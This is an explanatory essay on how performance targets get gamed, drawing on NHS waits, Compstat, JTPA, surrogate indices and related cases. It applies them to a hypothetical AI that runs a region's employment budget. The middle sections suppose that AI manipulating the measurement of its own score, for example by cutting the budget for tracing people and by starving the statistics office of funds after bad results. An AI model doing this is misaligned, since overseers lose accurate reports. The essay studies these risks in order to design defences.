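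Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, since nobody had systematically audited the data. Patient surveys help a little. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours. Only 77% of patients said they had, but that was up from 69% two years earlier. Bevan (2009) answered "no" to the question in his title, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, also has "no doubt" that the approach reduced waiting times. The comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom supports them on waiting times, but it can't show whether patients whose care no target covered were worse off as a result.

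### Recorded crime

In 1994 the New York police introduced Compstat, a system of crime maps, numerical targets and often combative meetings at which commanders answered for the figures in their areas. Many other American cities adopted it later. Eckhouse used federal crime data from 1990 to 2013 to compare 47 large cities before and after each adopted Compstat, allowing for changes that affected all cities in the same year.

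Outsiders can't usually see manipulation, because only the altered figure survives. Eckhouse found an exception in federal data, which record how often police class a reported crime as "unfounded", meaning that they decided it never happened. The mistaken belief that false rape reports are common gives police an excuse to class rapes this way. After a city adopted Compstat, the share of rapes classed as unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 28% of its average level. If better record-keeping had caused the rise, the share for murders and car thefts should also have changed, but Eckhouse found no meaningful change in either.

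Minor arrests also increased, by at least 3,500 a year in a typical city that adopted Compstat, which fits the model of the officer who needs something to show. Recorded serious crime did not fall, even though police who downgrade serious crimes should lower the recorded figure without any real decline. The study is observational, so another change that coincided with Compstat may explain part of these results, although Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime before cities adopted it.

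False records also mislead the people who rely on them. Eckhouse reports that in 2002 New York police recorded a series of related sexual assaults as trespass and other minor offences. Nobody noticed the pattern until the attacker confessed and a detective went back through the complaints.

### Checks from satellites and machines

Night-time light recorded by satellites tends to increase with economic activity, and a finance ministry can't easily fake it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used it to check official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. The same growth in light went with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate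 yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, also used satellite images and put the exaggeration at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

The evidence is indirect, because autocracies might differ from democracies in how much light their economies give off. Martinez tested many such differences, and none removed the gap. The gap was larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. He adds in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider verifies. Autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which others can check.

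China's central government judged local officials partly by air quality but relied on them to report it. An automatic monitoring programme began in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Cities automated on different days, and in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the figures just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have changed abruptly on the day of the switch, so the earlier figures were probably too low. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues report that underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after automation, which suggests that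 residents had been protecting themselves too little because they trusted the earlier figures.

### When an AI helps to produce its own score

An AI in charge still depends on people to supply its data. Training companies could report to the region's AI whatever earns them money, as ambulance services did with their response times. An AI that applies one decision rule everywhere may be easier to exploit, because a trick that works for one company works for all. If it sets each year's target from last year's result, good providers have a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote a remark about Soviet industry that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%.

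An AI could also examine every record and easily find a spike at 13 weeks. But if its own reward depends on the 13-week share, it gains nothing by looking. Bevan and Hood similarly report that Soviet supervisors overlooked manipulation because they answered for the same figures as the factories they supervised, and that those at the centre of government in England had little reason to look for evidence against their own successes.

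The AI may also influence the figure itself, through the rules, budgets and offices that produce it. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people leave the region's programmes and payroll data show 500 of them in work at 13 weeks. The statistics office can't trace another 100 and counts them as out of work, so the share is 50%. The AI proposes to leave untraceable people out of the calculation, which raises the share to 500 out of 900, or about 56%. To get the same rise through job-search help, it would have to put about 56 more people in work at roughly €33,000 each, or about €1.85 million in total. The rule change costs nothing, so a system that ranks proposals by cost per percentage point will put it first.

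The AI's next budget cuts the money for tracing people who are hard to find. The office loses track of another 100 people, 20 of whom have jobs. It now counts 480 people in work out of 800, or 60%. The share has risen from 50% although nobody has gained a job. An AI that learned from the pooled records of many regions could arrive at this budget without any information about what tracing is for, simply because regions that spent less on tracing tended to have higher shares.

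A careful statistician might well support the first change, since some untraceable people probably do have jobs. The AI can give a sensible reason for every change it adopts, but it biases the share by adopting only those that raise it. Suppose ten reasonable revisions to the rules are each equally likely to raise or lower the share by one point. A statistician who adopts all ten will on average leave the share unchanged, while an AI that adopts only those that raise it will on average add five points.

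More accurate data can also make results look worse. When Chinese cities automated their air pollution monitors, reported pollution rose by a third, although the air was no dirtier. An AI rewarded for reducing the reported figure would have learned to treat accurate monitoring as bad policy.

### Keeping the figures independent

The most direct defence is to have the measuring done by someone who gains nothing from the result. In the region, a separate statistics office would choose the definitions, receive the payroll data without going through the AI, and have its own budget for tracing people. When it needed to improve its methods, it could calculate one year's share by both the old and new methods, so that the AI would be neither rewarded nor penalised for the change.

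Such an office depends on politicians leaving it alone. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. The same day, President Donald Trump ordered the firing of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He accused her, without giving evidence, of rigging the figures to make him look bad. His officials pointed to the size of the revisions and argued that the bureau needed new leadership. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless. Statisticians explained that the bureau revises its estimates every month because many employers answer its survey late, and that the commissioner doesn't calculate the figures. McEntarfer later called her firing an attack on the bureau's independence.

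Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Earlier that month, the bureau had published a preliminary estimate that the economy had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than first reported. The White House treated this as proof that it had been right about the bureau. A correction of that size shows that the monthly estimates were inaccurate, but not that anyone falsified them. The bureau's own staff found the error by checking the survey against tax records.

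Even if nobody has since altered a number, future commissioners know they may be punished for publishing an unwelcome one. An AI could put a statistics office under similar pressure without threatening anyone, if it controlled the office's budget and tended to cut it after the office reported bad results.

### Audits, several measures and hidden measures

Independent staff still rely on records that other people fill in, so someone has to check a sample. If a training company has falsified 5% of its records, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one false record, and an auditor who checks 100 has a 99% chance. This assumes the auditor can recognise a false record, which often takes more than reading it. Eckhouse notes that journalists and investigators usually exposed downgraded crimes by interviewing witnesses again. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits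 of performance data and unpredictable visits by inspectors who talk to staff. Neither would stop a hospital from cancelling follow-up appointments, since its records of new patients were accurate.

Additional measures can help with that problem. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that if a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and sport count for nothing. Even a crude measure of a neglected subject reduces the pressure to drop it. The region could add pay, or the number of people in poor health who receive support. But people can manipulate each new measure too, so the region would have to think through how they might do it. Adding measures achieves little if they share a weakness. Tests in more subjects don't help if pupils cheat in all of them, and four employment measures that rely on the same tracing office would all rise when its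 budget fell.

People can't easily game a measure they don't know about. Bevan and Hood compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working or what speed sets them off. They propose that governments publish how they assess performance but keep some details secret until the assessment is over, then publish which measures they used. Their example of the danger of known thresholds is Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Judging by old records, statistical monitoring would have identified him by 1988, but they think he would have kept the number of deaths below the threshold if he had known it.

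Manheim warns that hidden measures seem unfair, that officials may leak them, and that people gradually work them out from who gets rewarded. Hidden measures therefore work best if the evaluator uses them once and then replaces them. Evaluators can also choose the measure, or its weight in the total, after the results are in. This allows favouritism, so Manheim suggests that they announce the procedure in advance and leave the choice to an uninvolved third party.

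Suppose the region names five measures in January and draws one by lot in December to set the AI's reward. An AI that maximises its expected reward will act exactly as if the region had rewarded the average of all five. The lottery therefore restrains it no more than using all five measures together would, and leaves the same gaps.

A measure that is missing from the list could reveal those gaps, as long as the AI can't find it in the files it reads and is never rewarded for its score on it. The ministry will want to act on what the hidden measure shows. But if it uses the same one every year to decide which systems to renew, that measure will shape the surviving systems even while it stays secret, as the 13-week share did in the ten-region example.

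## Results that arrive years after the decision

Even an honest, independently collected figure can arrive too late to be much use. It takes five years to find out whether a job has lasted five years, so governments usually judge programmes on an earlier figure, such as the 13-week share. That works only if early results predict later ones, and in employment policy they often don't.

### What delay does to learning

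Suppose the region rewards its AI according to the share of participants who are in work five years after leaving a programme. Participants in the first budget year leave by the end of that year, so their results are complete at the end of year six. By then the AI has drawn up six budgets without complete results for any of them, so a mistake in the first can recur in the next five. When it draws up its tenth budget, it has complete results for only the first four.

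Each result also reflects later decisions. Someone who finished a course in year one may have used a childcare scheme in year three and a wage subsidy in year four, both paid for by later budgets. If six budgets affect the five-year figure, and their effects are independent and equally variable, the budget the AI is judging accounts for only one-sixth of the variation they cause. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term "credit assignment" for dividing a result among the decisions behind it.

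The labour market changes during the wait for results. A five-year result describes a course taught about six years ago to people who then looked for work in the job market of that time. If the course trained bookkeepers, and software has since taken over much of their work, a good result does little to justify expanding it. Developers could instead train the AI on decisions with quick results, but what it learns may not carry over to decisions whose results take years.

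### Discounting

Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly multiply a future reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 a month, a benefit keeps 97% of its weight after three months, 55% after five years and about 38% after eight years. At 0.95 a month, it keeps less than 1% after eight years. A monthly factor of 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of nearly 13% a year. At 3.5% a year, which is closer to the rates governments use to appraise public projects, a benefit eight years away would keep 76%.

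Developers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons, because distant rewards make training noisy. But the choice is also political, because it sets how much a job in eight years is worth compared with a job today.

Suppose the region compares two new programmes, again with invented figures. Placement help moves people quickly into whatever jobs are open. Training teaches basic skills, and many who finish it take a further qualification before they look for work. Compared with no programme, placement help raises employment by 10 percentage points at 13 weeks but has no effect at five years. Training lowers employment by 5 points at 13 weeks and raises it by 8 at five years. Assume that the effects change linearly between those dates and stay constant afterwards.

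| What the region counts, per 100 participants | Placement help | Training | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra people in work at 13 weeks | 10 | −5 | Placement help |
| Extra people in work at five years | 0 | 8 | Training |
| Extra months of work over five years | 290 | 87 | Placement help |
| Extra months of work over ten years | 290 | 567 | Training |
| The same, discounted at 0.99 a month | 235 | 233 | Placement help, just |

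Measuring for longer doesn't always favour the programme with the longer-lasting benefit. Placement help provides far more work in total over the first five years, and training's total overtakes it only about seven years after people leave. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, that takes about ten years. At 0.98, training never catches up, even if its benefit lasts for ever. If the reward counts only the 13-week figure, later work doesn't count, whatever the discount factor.

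### Programmes whose effects grew or faded

Real training programmes often take years to show results too. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, pooled estimates from over 200 studies of employment programmes. On average, the effects were close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after people finished. Programmes that build skills had larger average gains. The choice of measure also matters. Their earlier review, *Active Labor Market Policy Evaluations* (2010), found that studies were more likely to report a positive effect if they used registered unemployment than if they used employment or earnings, but people can leave an unemployment register without finding a job.

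In California's GAIN programme for welfare recipients, Riverside County pressed people to take a job quickly, while Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego put more weight on education and training. Riverside's early results were the best, and other places copied its approach. Economists later compared the sites over nine years and found that the quick-job approach did better at first, but training did relatively better in the later years. This evidence is weaker than that from an ordinary experiment because people were randomly assigned to the programme within each county, but not to the counties themselves, so the economists had to adjust for differences between counties.

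The wait was longer still in Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment that began in 1994. It offered randomly chosen families in public housing a voucher to move to a neighbourhood with little poverty. For years the evaluations found no clear gain in the parents' earnings. Tax records later showed that children who moved with a voucher, and were under 13 when their families joined, earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than they would have without the move. Older children did not gain and may have lost slightly. An AI that judged the scheme by the parents' employment would have ended it long before anyone could see its main benefit.

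### A training programme that rewarded early results

The United States has tried rewarding early results on a large scale. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded training, subsidised work and job-search help for poor people through more than 600 local centres. The law required the Department of Labor to assess each centre's "return on investment in human capital", which in practice means the lasting gain in earnings that its training causes.

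Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, explain why the department did not measure how much training raised participants' earnings. Nobody can observe what participants would have earned without training, and an experiment to estimate this at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department instead measured how many participants had a job on the day the centre closed their case, and what those jobs paid. It adjusted each centre's target for the local economy and the kind of people the centre served, but the score still included participants who would have found a job anyway.

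According to Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a successful centre could receive a reward of 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget. The centre could spend this money more flexibly, but its staff got no bonus.

Centres soon learned to choose when to report a person's outcome. Under the previous programme, some had kept people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them, to avoid reporting a failure. JTPA therefore required a centre to close a case once 90 days had passed without any service. Courty and Marschke found that centres typically closed the case at once if the person had a job. Otherwise they waited until the person found work or the 90 days ran out. Had they reported everyone on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

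Centres also timed case closures around the end of the financial year. A centre just above its target tended to carry its unemployed participants over into the next year. A centre far above its target, or too far below to reach it, closed their cases straight away so that they wouldn't lower the next year's score. The centres that did this most also had the smallest earnings gains per person, which Courty and Marschke take as a sign that managing the dates used up resources meant for training.

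In 1990 the department began replacing these measures with employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed, the same interval as the region's 13 weeks. It also dropped a measure of cost per job found, because that had discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke then surveyed managers at the centres that had taken part in the experiment. Nine of the 11 who answered questions on the new measures said their staff now followed people until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and staff pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. After that, the managers said, they offered no more counselling or job-finding help and did not contact the person again. The survey was small and most managers answered from memory, but it suggests the reform mainly moved the date on which a participant needed to have a job.

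### How well the early scores predicted later gains

The experiment at the 16 centres also let researchers test the early scores directly. Its first report on earnings came out in 1993, three years after the department began to replace the original measures. Because accepted applicants were given access to the programme at random, researchers could estimate its effect on different kinds of people. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and recent work. They compared each group's average early score with the programme's effect on that group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, analysing men and women separately.

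The groups' early scores had almost no relationship to how much they gained. Across 32 comparisons, the early score explained at most about 12% of the variation in effects between groups, and usually less than 3%. In many comparisons, groups with higher scores gained less. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly pay when the case closed was associated with a gain in earnings about $580 smaller over 18 months. The most favourable result for earnings was among men, where a group with an employment rate 10 percentage points higher at three months gained about $1,900 more over 30 months. Both results narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5% level. Waiting three months to measure, as the department did after 1990, usually made the relationship weaker.

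Part of the explanation is that good training can lead to more training, which keeps people out of work for a while and raises their earnings later. Heckman and colleagues list six other studies of the same question, of which four reached similar conclusions and two were mixed. The most favourable of the six covered a single course for home health aides, which probably didn't lead many people into further study.

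Selecting applicants who were likely to score well seems to have done little harm in JTPA. Heckman and colleagues found that it made the programme only slightly more or less efficient. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with poor prospects, against the centre's financial interest. An AI rewarded on the score would not favour those applicants unless somebody gave it that preference.

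Choosing the wrong services could do more damage, and the records might not show it. Heckman and colleagues give an invented example. Group A gains 100 from classroom training and 40 from job-search help, while group B gains 30 from classroom training and 40 from job-search help. On the early measure, job-search help scores 40 for both groups and classroom training scores 20 or less. Staff who care about the gains send A to classroom training and B to job-search help, for a combined gain of 140, but staff who care about the score send both to job-search help, for a combined gain of 80. The records then show the same score and the same gain for both groups. An AI trained on those records couldn't learn that A would have gained more from classroom training, because nobody in A took it.

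The study could also miss an effect in the other direction. If the rewards made staff work harder and this raised every participant's gain by $100, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

### Combining several early indicators

A government that can't wait for the late result can at least choose better early indicators, also called surrogates, which are early figures that help to predict it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several of them. The method needs two sets of data. One comes from a trial of the new programme that has recorded the early indicators but hasn't run long enough to show the late result. The other consists of older records that contain both the indicators and the result, though they needn't show who took part in which programme.

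1. In the older records, analysts estimate the late result to expect for a person with given early indicators and a given background. This expected result is the surrogate index.
2. They calculate the index for everyone in the trial.
3. They subtract the comparison group's average index from the average for the people who were offered the programme. The difference is the estimated late effect.

Suppose the early indicators for the region's two new programmes are having a job at 13 weeks and having enrolled on a further course. In the older records, otherwise similar people are 30 percentage points more likely to be in work at five years if they had an early job, and 40 points more likely if they had enrolled. Placement help raises early employment by 10 points and doesn't affect enrolment, so its predicted effect at five years is 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. Training lowers early employment by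 5 points and raises enrolment by 25, so its predicted effect is (0.3 × −5) + (0.4 × 25), or 8.5 points. The true effects are 0 for placement help and 8 points for training. The index overstates the effect of placement help by 3 points, but it still ranks training first, whereas early employment alone would rank placement help first.

The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that who gets the programme in the trial be random, or as good as random once analysts allow for people's backgrounds. A proper experiment guarantees this. Surrogacy requires that once analysts know a person's early indicators and background, knowing whether that person took part does not help them predict the late result. The indicators must therefore capture every route by which the programme affects that result. Placement help violates this if the jobs it leads to end sooner than other early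 jobs. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores miss. Comparability requires that the early indicators predict the late result in the same way in the older records as in the trial.

Nobody can test the three assumptions with these two data sets alone, because neither contains both the programme and the late result. Using more indicators makes surrogacy more plausible. In another example from the paper, an advertiser judges adverts by clicks because clicks have correlated with purchases in the past. A misleading advert then attracts many clicks but sells nothing. An advertiser who also recorded how long people stayed on the site would be harder to fool.

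Athey and colleagues tested the method on the Californian GAIN programme. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and treated data from the other three counties as older records by ignoring who had taken part. An index made from the first six quarters of data came close to the effect on employment that the experiment had found over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller. An index can be more precise than the measured long-term result because it leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later lives.

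This is consistent with the failure of the JTPA scores because the two tests measured different things. JTPA scored outcomes, whereas the surrogate index estimates an effect by comparing people who were offered a programme with similar people who were not. Much of what went wrong in JTPA may therefore have come from confusing outcomes with effects, rather than from measuring too early. The Californian test also followed people for a year and a half, compared with 13 weeks in JTPA.

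However, this was a single test in one state, using programmes of the same general kind that ran at about the same time. It showed how well the index estimated the effect of Riverside's programme compared with no programme. An AI that divides a budget has to rank quick placement against training, which is harder because the two may affect later work in different ways. Athey and colleagues recognise that one study is not enough reason to trust surrogacy, and they propose a library of indices, each tested against long-term results from several programmes.

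### The surrogate paradox

An indicator can mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In the surrogate paradox, a decision improves an indicator associated with good results but makes the result worse.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), an American study that began in the late 1980s. Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, against 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early. The indicator was accurate, and the drugs improved it as intended, but they more than doubled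 the death rate.

A decision can improve an indicator and still worsen the result in at least two ways. It may do harm by a route that the indicator doesn't capture, as the heart drugs apparently did by provoking other, fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Or the indicator and the result may share a cause, such as motivation, so that changing the indicator does nothing for the result, as in the causal kind of Goodhart failure. In that case, there is no benefit to offset even a small harm from the decision.

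The paradox can also occur when the indicator really does improve the result and the decision has no other effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early job raises the chance of being in work at five years by 40 percentage points for half of 100 job-seekers, and makes no difference for the other half, who would find steady work anyway. A new placement scheme concentrates on the second half, who are easier to place. It puts 20 more of them into early jobs, but it neglects the first half, and 8 fewer of them find one. Early employment rises by 12 people, yet about 3 fewer people are in work at five years. Employment at five years falls because the scheme moved early jobs away from the people who benefited from them, even though early jobs harmed nobody and helped people on average.

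Larger samples wouldn't reveal any of this if they recorded only the indicator. The CAST investigators found the harm because they counted deaths.

### When an AI selects on the indicator

Suppose the region has tested its surrogate index on 50 past programmes and found that it predicts their five-year effects well. Officials designed those programmes without knowing the index, so few of them would have raised enrolment on further courses without also teaching something. An AI that searches for the highest index has no reason to keep to such programmes, and could propose enrolling participants on a free two-day course. If this raised enrolment by 60 percentage points, the index would predict 24 extra people in work per 100 participants, nearly three times the figure for real training, even though the true effect might be zero.

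In the older records, enrolment predicted lasting work because people had chosen demanding courses and stayed on them. The AI's choice breaks that relationship, so comparability fails too. This is an extremal Goodhart failure, and a library of indices would also be vulnerable to it if an AI could search for programmes that none of the library's studies covered.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, argues that correlation with the goal is the wrong test of an indicator. It uses the example of the Watt governor, which works because it keeps matching an engine's steam supply to the load, letting in more steam when the load rises and less when it falls. By analogy, an indicator remains useful only while further improvements in it bring matching improvements in the goal, and a past correlation doesn't show how long that will last as optimisation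 pressure increases.

The region can check this only on programmes that the AI has selected. It could run each one as a trial and follow the participants for five years, but the AI would make several more budgets before the results arrived. Intermediate results would help. If the index predicts that the two-day course will lead to 24 extra people in work at five years, and a trial finds none after one year, officials have reason to stop expanding it, though the same rule would sometimes end good training that takes longer to show results.

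Courty and Marschke describe JTPA as a cycle in which the department set a measure, centres found ways to exploit it, and the department noticed and revised it. The department took about eight years to begin replacing one measure, the employment rate on the day a case closed. An AI that tests budgets in a simulator could find a weakness in the new measure within days, but evidence of the harm would take as long to arrive as before.

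## Separating the effect of a decision from everything else

Even a prompt and accurate figure measures only an outcome, not how much a decision changed it. Suppose the region introduces a wage subsidy and its employment rate rises from 70% to 71%. If the rate would have fallen to 69% without the subsidy, the effect is 2 percentage points. If it would have risen to 71.5%, the effect is −0.5 points. Statisticians write the effect as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the decision and Y(0) is the outcome without it. They call the outcome that didn't happen the counterfactual.

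A region either introduces a subsidy or doesn't, so no office can record the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the other choice. Analysts have to use a stand-in, such as the region's own past, a similar region, or people who applied for a place in a programme and lost the lottery.

### What raw outcomes reward

An AI rewarded on outcomes is rewarded partly for luck. Suppose one AI raises its region's employment rate by 0.3 points a year, and another AI in a similar region has no effect. Other causes move each region's rate up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The useless AI will then have the better figure in about 42% of years. If a ministry averages five years, the useless AI will still have the better average about 32% of the time.

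Governments tend to replace a system after a bad year, and a bad year is usually partly bad luck. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5, a region that is 2 points below its usual employment rate will on average be only 1 point below it a year later. Whichever AI takes over will seem to have caused that 1-point recovery.

Easy conditions can also raise an AI's score. A mediocre AI in a region with a growing port can outscore a good one in a region whose mines are closing. An AI that chooses where to run its programmes can learn to put them in towns that were about to improve anyway.

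### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the most in any year of that decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days on a first offence. He appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint lenient ones. In the first half of 1956, licence suspensions for speeding rose to 5,398, from 231 a year earlier. Deaths for the whole year fell to 284, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives.

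Campbell and Ross's *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* lists six other possible explanations for such a fall in traffic deaths. Something else may have happened that year, such as unusually dry weather. Roads and medical care may have been improving for years. Publicity about the 1955 deaths may have made drivers more careful. Officials may have changed how they collected the figures. The number of deaths may vary a lot from year to year. Lastly, a less extreme year tends to follow an extreme one, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

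In their study of Connecticut's 1955 crackdown on speeding, Donald Campbell and H. Laurence Ross worried most about regression to the mean. The high death toll that year probably caused the crackdown, and deaths were likely to fall after such a bad year anyway. The effects of an earthquake are easier to estimate because earthquakes don't happen in response to last year's road deaths. An AI that intervenes wherever the figures are worst will have the same problem as Connecticut every time.

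A longer series made the fall look less impressive. The rise from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice as large as the fall that followed, and deaths had fallen by nearly as much in other years. But deaths didn't rise in any year from 1956 to 1959.

Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956, and further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. But Rhode Island's rate climbed every year from then to 1959 while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and its neighbours steadily widened. Regression to the mean could explain the 1956 drop, but hardly three more years of divergence. The most powerful statistical test narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Campbell and Ross concluded that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had reduced deaths.

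The state also changed which comparison it stressed as the year's figures came in. At the end of June 1956, Ribicoff cited both the fall in deaths from the year before and the contrast with the national trend. By early September the year's death toll was 194, almost the same as the 195 of a year earlier, so officials instead cited the 7% rise nationally and the fact that people were driving more. When the year ended with fewer deaths than 1955, Ribicoff cited the fall again. Each comparison was reasonable. An AI that writes its own evaluations would have thousands of reasonable comparisons to choose from, so somebody else should choose the comparison before the results arrive.

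### Troubled Families in England

In April 2012 the British government launched the £448 million Troubled Families programme to "turn around" 120,000 families in England with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. It paid councils partly by results. According to CIPFA's *No benefit from Troubled Families programme* (2016), a council could receive up to £4,000 for each family it worked with. By 2015 the responsible department claimed a success rate of almost 100%, as Mills (2016) recalled in a sceptical blog post.

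The independent *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) compared families in the programme with others that councils had identified as eligible but not yet enrolled. The two groups were very different from the start. A year before the programme, 57% of the participating families had an adult on out-of-work benefits, against 28% of the others. The evaluators therefore matched families with similar characteristics and histories before comparing them.

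Eighteen months after the start, 45.3% of adults in both matched groups were claiming out-of-work benefits. In the programme group, 40.7% had a job, compared with 43.6% in the comparison group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evaluators found no consistent effect on crime, school attendance or child welfare either. In a separate survey, participating families were more likely to say they were managing well financially and felt in control of their lives.

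Almost all the families in the Troubled Families programme could have met the payment conditions even if the programme did nothing for them. Families enter such a programme when their problems are severe, and some would improve anyway. Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme ‘had no significant impact’* (2016) quotes the evaluators as writing that "similar changes were observed for comparable non-participants", but the councils' payments did not depend on that comparison.

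Only 56 councils supplied the evaluation with usable data on individuals, and the quality varied. The evaluators assumed that anyone they couldn't find in employment records had no job. Some councils had also begun to work in similar ways with families outside the programme, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Day and colleagues thought serious bias unlikely, partly because the survey agreed with the official records, but they could not rule it out. Their results are evidence against a large effect within 18 months, but a small or slow effect remains possible.

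According to *The first Troubled Families Programme*, the government redesigned the evaluation for the programme's next phase and planned to follow families for five years. *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* later reported positive effects on several outcomes, again using a matched comparison group.

*Reforms as experiments* (Campbell, 1969) explains why officials may not want such comparisons. Without a comparable group or concrete evidence, administrators have more control over what people say about their programmes, and criticism of a failure does less damage. An AI whose licence depends on its reported success would benefit from the same ambiguity.

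### The thermostat problem

A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days, so the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who looked only at the fuel bills and the room temperature would find no relation between them and might conclude that heating doesn't work. Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat, and it applies to any government that successfully counteracts events.

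In symbols,

outcome = a × action + disturbance

The outcome is the difference between the region's employment rate and its usual level. The action is spending above or below the usual budget, in units of €10 million, and the disturbance is the combined effect of everything else on the rate. Each extra €10 million raises the rate by *a* percentage points. If the AI foresees the disturbance and cancels it exactly, by setting the action to −disturbance / *a*, the outcome is always zero. The employment rate then never changes, so spending and employment are uncorrelated in the records.

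Suppose a is 1. A factory closure would lower employment by 3 points, so the AI spends an extra €30 million. The next year a boom would raise employment by 2 points, so the AI spends €20 million less. Employment is 70% in both years. An analyst who sees that spending changed and employment didn't may advise the region to stop spending. If the region does so, the next closure will lower employment by 3 points.

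Less exact control can make the records more misleading. Suppose one unit of action changes the outcome by a, and the AI cancels a share b of every disturbance. The outcome is then (1 − b) × disturbance, and the action is −b × disturbance / a. Dividing the outcome by the action gives an apparent effect of a × (1 − 1/b).

| Share of the disturbance the AI cancels | True effect of €10 million | Apparent effect |
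|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | −3 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 150% | 1 | 0.33 |

If an AI spends half as much as it should to counter job losses, its records will make the spending look as if it destroys jobs, because the AI spends most in the worst years and jobs are still lost in those years.

Forecasting errors don't solve the problem either. The economist Nick Rowe, quoted in Washington Monthly, describes a driver who presses the accelerator on hills to keep a steady speed. The driver misjudges some hills, so the speed varies a little. But if the driver uses all the available information well, those errors are unrelated to how hard the driver pressed the pedal, so the correlation between the pedal and the speed is still zero.

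In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller of this kind. The controller's action directly affected the outcome, but the correlation between them was 0.002. The action's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, even though the disturbance reached the controller only through the outcome. Kennaway shows that this pattern persists with different controller settings and with more data. Any method that assumes causes and effects must be correlated therefore fails on such a system.

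Recording the disturbance doesn't help if the AI cancels it exactly. Whenever the disturbance is −3, the action is 3, so the analyst never sees a closure and the spending separately. The region needs some spending that doesn't depend on events. In each district, the AI could toss a coin to decide whether to add €2 million to its chosen budget or subtract €2 million. If employment ends up on average 0.4 points higher in the districts that received the extra money, the €4 million difference has raised employment by 0.4 points, which recovers the true effect of 1 point per €10 million.

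### How many regions a test needs

The coin toss works only if there are enough districts for other causes to average out. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of regions needed in each is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a policy with no effect would pass the test 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so a real effect of the stated size would pass 80% of the time. To detect an effect of 0.3 points when results vary by 1 point, a government needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 174 independent regions in each group. For an effect half as large, it needs about 697.

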